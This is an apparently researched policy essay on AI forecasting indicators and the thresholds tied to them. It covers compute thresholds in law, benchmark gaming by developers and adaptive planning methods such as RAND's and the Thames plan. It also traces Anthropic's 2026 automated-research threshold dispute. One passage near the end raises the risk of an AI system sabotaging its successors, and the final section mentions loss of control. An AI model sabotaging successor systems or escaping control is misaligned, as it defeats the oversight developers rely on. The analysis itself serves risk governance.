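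Legal thresholds based on training compute can weaken even if nobody tries to avoid them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law for frontier developers starts at 10²⁶. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 27 months. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, was well below both thresholds. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, or by training it on a stronger model's answers. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but this doesn't close the gaps left by these two methods.

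There is no clear public case of a developer stopping a training run just short of a legal limit. Economists detect tax avoidance by looking for incomes bunched just below a tax threshold, and a regulator could look for the same pattern in training compute. Outsiders probably couldn't detect it, because their estimates of training compute are too imprecise.

### Trends that companies pay to continue

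Publishing an indicator can also help its forecast come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. The semiconductor industry then built its technology plans around this trend. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company expected to fall behind if it departed from it.

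Sarma and colleagues think optimistic AI forecasts attract funding in a similar way, but they offer no evidence. METR published its time-horizon chart in March 2025, too late to have caused the progress it described. Time horizons have since grown much faster than that trend. If developers had treated the chart as a schedule, as chip makers treated Moore's law, their models would probably have stayed closer to the trend. The chart may still have encouraged investors to spend more.

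OpenAI's 2020 scaling curve is a better candidate for a self-fulfilling indicator. Developers could use it to justify larger training runs, and GPT-3 soon followed. The curve relates loss to computing power regardless of date, so spending could not make it true, but spending could help developers reach each point sooner. Investment can therefore fulfil a projection of loss over time much more easily than one of loss against computing power.

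This history is suggestive, but OpenAI might have paid for larger models anyway, and no published study appears to have isolated the effect of an AI chart on investment. Budget papers or investment memos that cite a particular chart to justify spending would be better evidence. If charts do attract investment, the trends they show will be more dependable while the money lasts, but several could break at once when it runs out.

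### How well do the remedies work?

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) considers some of these failures unavoidable, so a remedy can only make an indicator last longer or make its failure easier to see. Private test sets do both. For instance, outsiders could use the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could not see to check whether its models had merely memorised answers. But a tester who sends private questions to a model on the developer's servers reveals them to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the tester may have no way to check that it complies.

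Changing the questions is not enough. Arena users ask new questions every day, but Meta's customised entry still ranked second because the voters' tastes had not changed. The organisers would also need to change how they judge answers, which would mean that new scores could not be compared directly with old ones. Running the old and new measures side by side for a while would let forecasters relate the two sets of scores.

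Using several indicators makes tuning easier to notice. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* retrospectively ranks the model 15th of the 101 it tracked at release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The large gap between that rank and second place is a good reason to investigate. Averaging four measures with independent errors of equal size also halves the effect of luck. Both benefits disappear if developers train for all the measures at once.

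An outside evaluator uncovered the cheating in Texarkana, and users noticed the problem with Llama 4 because they could download the model and compare. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, an auditor needs access to confirm that customers get the version that was tested. The auditor should be independent of whoever set the target because, as Goodhart points out, authorities may overlook manipulation to claim success. Singh and colleagues propose that LMArena permanently publish every private score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would be especially useful because readers could then correct for luck.

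### Secret tests and public reasons

In June 2026, the US government ordered a classified hacking benchmark. Developers cannot easily tune a model for a test they know nothing about, but if officials delay a model because of a secret score, neither the developer nor the public can check whether the delay was a mistake. Lucas argued that economists can predict how people will respond to a policy only if those people understand the rule. By the same reasoning, developers who have to guess at a secret threshold may become needlessly cautious or take more risks, and officials would struggle to predict which.

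Some thresholds have to be public. A chip maker can't obey an export limit without knowing what it is, so the government has to rely on measuring several properties and revising the rule quickly.

For model tests, an agency could publish the abilities it tests, the scoring method and the threshold, but keep the questions secret. Before testing, it could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. After the decision, it could release the questions so that anyone could confirm they were the originals and judge whether they were fair. Questions about building weapons would have to stay secret, so an independent auditor with security clearance would need to check those. Released questions can't be reused, so the agency would need to pay for a new test every time it justified a decision this way.

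## How can plans be tied to signposts in advance?

Publishing a threshold achieves little if nobody has decided what to do when a model reaches it. Military planners and flood engineers have worked out ways to make that decision beforehand. They start with the plan, ask what would make it fail, and look for early signs of that failure.

### Find the assumption that could break the plan

In 1993 James Dewar and colleagues at RAND published *assumption-based planning*, a method they had developed for the US Army, whose long-range plans had assumed that the Soviet Union would remain its main enemy. It has five steps:

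1. List the assumptions behind the plan. An assumption is important if planners would have to change the plan substantially on learning that it was false.
2. Pick out the vulnerable assumptions, which something plausible could break during the plan's lifetime.
3. Choose signposts that would show a vulnerable assumption starting to fail.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which help to keep the assumption true.
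5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Listing a plan's assumptions is hard because people rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Suppose a government decides at the end of 2026 to have an AI testing agency fully working by the end of 2029. That three-year schedule makes sense only if AI progresses slowly, but its officials may never write that assumption down.

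| Assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not complete month-long software projects before 2030 | The recent pace continues | METR's time horizon reaches a set level | Seek an international agreement on the pace of automated AI research | Hire a small testing team now |
| Developers will keep giving testers early access | A developer falls out with the government | A leading model comes out without prior testing | Make access a legal duty | Learn to test models after release |
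| Dangerous hacking skills will take at least a year to reach models anyone can download | Open-weight developers catch up faster | The gap measured by Britain's AI Security Institute | Agree release standards with those developers | Fund faster repairs to public computer systems |

The assumption about hacking skills has already failed, because the institute's latest estimate of the gap is four to seven months. The government should start that hedging action now, without waiting for a signpost.

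In Dewar's method, planners judge whether a failure is plausible, not how probable it is. This suits AI, where nobody can count past cases, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on each hedge. The method also covers only the assumptions somebody has noticed.

### Pathways on the Thames

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed *dynamic adaptive policy pathways* for plans that consist of a series of decisions spread over decades. Planners first work out the conditions under which each possible action would stop meeting its goal, its *adaptation tipping point*. A sea wall, for instance, might protect a town until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres. They then estimate when that would happen under different climate scenarios, perhaps 2060 in one and 2090 in another. Finally, they draw something like a metro map, on which each action is a line that ends at its tipping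 point and connects to the actions that could replace it.

This kind of plan doesn't require climate scientists to agree on the date, because the wall fails at 60 centimetres whenever that happens. The map also shows which early decisions would rule out later ones. For example, if the town allows houses right behind the wall, it may have no room for a wider wall later.

London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan is the best-known example, although its designers developed their approach before Haasnoot's paper appeared. The Environment Agency, which runs the plan, has kept several options open for the end of the century, including improving the Thames Barrier and building a new barrier downstream. It tracks ten indicators, including sea level, storm surge height, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. It reviews them every five years and reconsiders the whole plan every ten.

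In its 2023 update, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also intends to choose an option for the barrier by 2040 so that the new defences are working by 2070. Allowing thirty years is realistic, because the present barrier was not working until 1982, 29 years after the flood of 1953 killed about 300 people in England.

The reviews also protect the plan from noisy data. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in any earlier winter, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. If the plan had used one winter's closures as a trigger, that rain could have started an enormous building project.

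### How early must the trigger come?

The Thames dates follow from a rule that applies to any trigger. The trigger has to come before the limit by at least the time needed to detect it and act on it. If a measure rises by a steady amount each year,

trigger = limit − yearly rise × (years to detect + years to act)

Suppose a barrier can cope with 90 centimetres of sea level rise, the sea rises one centimetre a year, and detection and building together take 30 years. The trigger should then be set at 60 centimetres.

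Many AI measures double at regular intervals instead. If *d* is the doubling time, the measure doubles (detection time + action time)/*d* times before the response is complete, so

trigger = limit / 2^((detection time + action time)/*d*)

If a measure doubles every 3.6 months, and detection and action together take 10.8 months, the measure will double three times before the response is ready. The trigger should therefore be one eighth of the limit.

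METR's time horizon has recently doubled about that fast. Suppose the government wants its response ready before the 50% horizon reaches one work month (167 hours). The table shows where to set the trigger at the recent pace and at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured in early 2025.

| Time to detect and act | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
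|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 117 hours | 84 hours |
| 10.8 months | 57 hours | 21 hours |
| 16 months | 34 hours | 8 hours |

A government that needed 10.8 months and relied on the older trend would have set its trigger at 57 hours, which leaves only about five and a half months at the recent pace. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026 would not have set off this trigger, although it was already past the correct trigger of 21 hours.

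The crossing would also have been hard to detect. The recent trend implies that the leading models passed 21 hours around June. But METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it did not publish results from a longer set of tasks until November. A planner should therefore check that the measurement will still be reliable at the trigger level.

Early triggers bring more false alarms, so they best suit actions that do little harm if the alarm is false. In the example, a government could start drafting emergency powers at eight hours and hiring staff at 21 hours, but wait for stronger evidence before placing any restrictions on developers.

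### If-then commitments

Several AI companies have promised to act when a model becomes dangerous. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability, and usually to delay the model if they are not. An *alert threshold* is set below the dangerous level to leave time for preparation. In April 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its alert threshold for hacking. Google did not think the model had reached the dangerous level, but it thought a revision might within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

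Anthropic's early policy included a similar margin, a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in method. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses as a baseline, a sixfold buffer would give almost ten months' notice. If progress doubled in speed, which Anthropic defines as fitting two years of progress into one, yearly growth would be 81-fold and the notice would shrink to about five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. That is a fair objection to the number six, but without any number, outsiders can't easily tell whether a warning came early enough.

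Most company frameworks are even vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often relied on vague words such as "severe". Most reserved the right to decide case by case whether to take important steps such as pausing development.

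The scores cover companies' written promises, not what they do. A young industry could hardly match aviation, but immaturity explains only part of the weakness, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Vagueness also has legal consequences. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

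### RAND's triggers for thinking again

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers, which would start only a review of the assumptions behind slower scenarios. The first is the automation of more than half of AI research, and the second is AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks.

The software trigger doesn't specify a success rate, so two officials who agree on the data could still start the review months apart. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it should reach two weeks around the start of 2027. The 80% horizon is about five times shorter and would take roughly another eight months to get there.

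Sarma and colleagues also recommend timing each action by the evidence relevant to it. For example, new capabilities should prompt changes in safety and security, while workforce policy can respond to job losses and other effects already visible in the market. Under the timing rule, this works only for workforce measures that take effect quickly. Their advice on workforce policy is therefore hard to reconcile with their warning that retraining programmes and portable benefits take years to set up.

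### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In 2026 Anthropic came close to one of its own thresholds, and people disagreed about whether it had crossed it. The threshold concerns automated AI research, and Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

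- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in the documents it filed before going public. METR and Ajeya Cotra published their views in the same weeks.

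| Date in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
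| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The August figure was closer to the threshold than the public could tell. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

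Cotra relied on METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion and had not seen the unredacted evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic did not immediately comment on the estimate. Anthropic's filing of 10 November accepted Cotra's conclusion, but because it expected the doubling to happen, whereas Cotra thought it already had.

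Anthropic never specified how certain it had to be that the threshold was crossed, so more data would not have settled the disagreement. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold requires a central estimate of at least 2, Anthropic had not crossed it. If it is enough that the data cannot rule out a doubling, Anthropic had crossed it. If the whole interval has to lie above 2, Anthropic might not cross it for a long time. The second reading makes the most sense for an early warning, since a late response could do a lot of harm and the first steps Anthropic plans take fairly little effort.

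Allowing an expectation to meet the threshold was a good decision, because it can add lead time. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only afterwards. METR dates the change of pace to October 2025, 13 months before the company's announcement. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast now and reveal the forecast later, so that readers could judge how good it was.

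### Thresholds that move

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was already finding it harder to rule out that an earlier version of the research threshold had been crossed, and the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. The company rewrote its whole policy that month and reworded the research threshold again in April and July. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it decided that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

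The reason is sensible, but the July change leaves a gap. If AI came to do nearly all of Anthropic's research while a chip shortage held the overall pace steady, the company would not cross the threshold, even though an AI system would have far more opportunity to sabotage its successors. A threshold for that danger should depend on how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's policy covers sabotage by AI separately, but with less demanding plans.

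Anthropic has also relaxed a requirement shortly before it applied. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, the company narrowed the group of insiders that those protections had to stop. It argued that the dangers did not depend much on theft by insiders. That may be right, but a change made so close to a deadline is hard to tell from an excuse. The Thames plan was also revised, but its managers made their own task harder by bringing a deadline forward. Companies could address this problem by delaying any relaxation for six months and reporting results under both the old and new wording until then.

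### Triggers that nobody has to obey

Anthropic's older policy contained a trigger for stopping training. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would have stopped once AI reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The February 2026 policy dropped this pledge. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider, adds that the company could always revise the policy, so the old pledge was never as binding as it looked.

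Anthropic now plans to respond to a crossing of the research threshold by logging all critical development work, having AI check the logs for threats, pursuing ambitious security research, and publishing its progress for outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

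Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over all its competitors. The second is when every competitor with a similarly powerful model can make a strong case that its model is safe, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but its managers would decide at the time.

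Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is strong, but it supports giving the decision to a body that can bind every developer. Anthropic accepts this and recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have done so. Until such a body exists, Anthropic's threshold is closer to a signpost than a trigger, like the scientific panel's alerts to the EU's AI Office.

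### Preparing without a warning

Some researchers would rather depend less on warnings. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) argue in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that governments often can't estimate how likely an AI risk is or how much harm it would do, and that conclusive evidence may come too late. The short guide they present, written with the support of the Canadian AI institute Mila, therefore recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, stopping harm from spreading and keeping the ability to adapt. The post appeared on a site run by the OECD, but the views are the writers' own.

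A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is safer from an AI-assisted cyber attack, even if nobody predicted the attack. This protection doesn't depend on a threshold that someone has to choose or that a developer could game. It would also help after an ordinary power cut, but the hospital has to pay for it every year.

The case for permanent protection depends on how reliable warnings are. Suppose a serious attack has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost a country $1 billion. Permanent protection costs $30 million a year and prevents the loss. A response activated only after a warning costs $5 million a year to keep ready and $100 million each time it is used, and false alarms trigger it in 10% of years without an attack. If warnings come in time for 90% of attacks, this second option costs about $24 million a year on average, including the damage from missed attacks.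 If they come in time for only 60%, it costs about $38 million. The two options cost the same at about 77%. Nobody can show that AI indicators are that reliable, so permanent protection looks like the better choice for risks of this kind.

It is less convincing for harms that a society could not absorb, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered virus or the loss of control over very capable AI. Resilience also takes time to build, since a country can't build vaccine factories during the first week of an outbreak. In Dewar's terms, these preparations are hedging actions, and a government can begin the cheaper ones before any signpost appears. It would still need a trigger for measures too costly to keep in place permanently, such as halting the training of new models.
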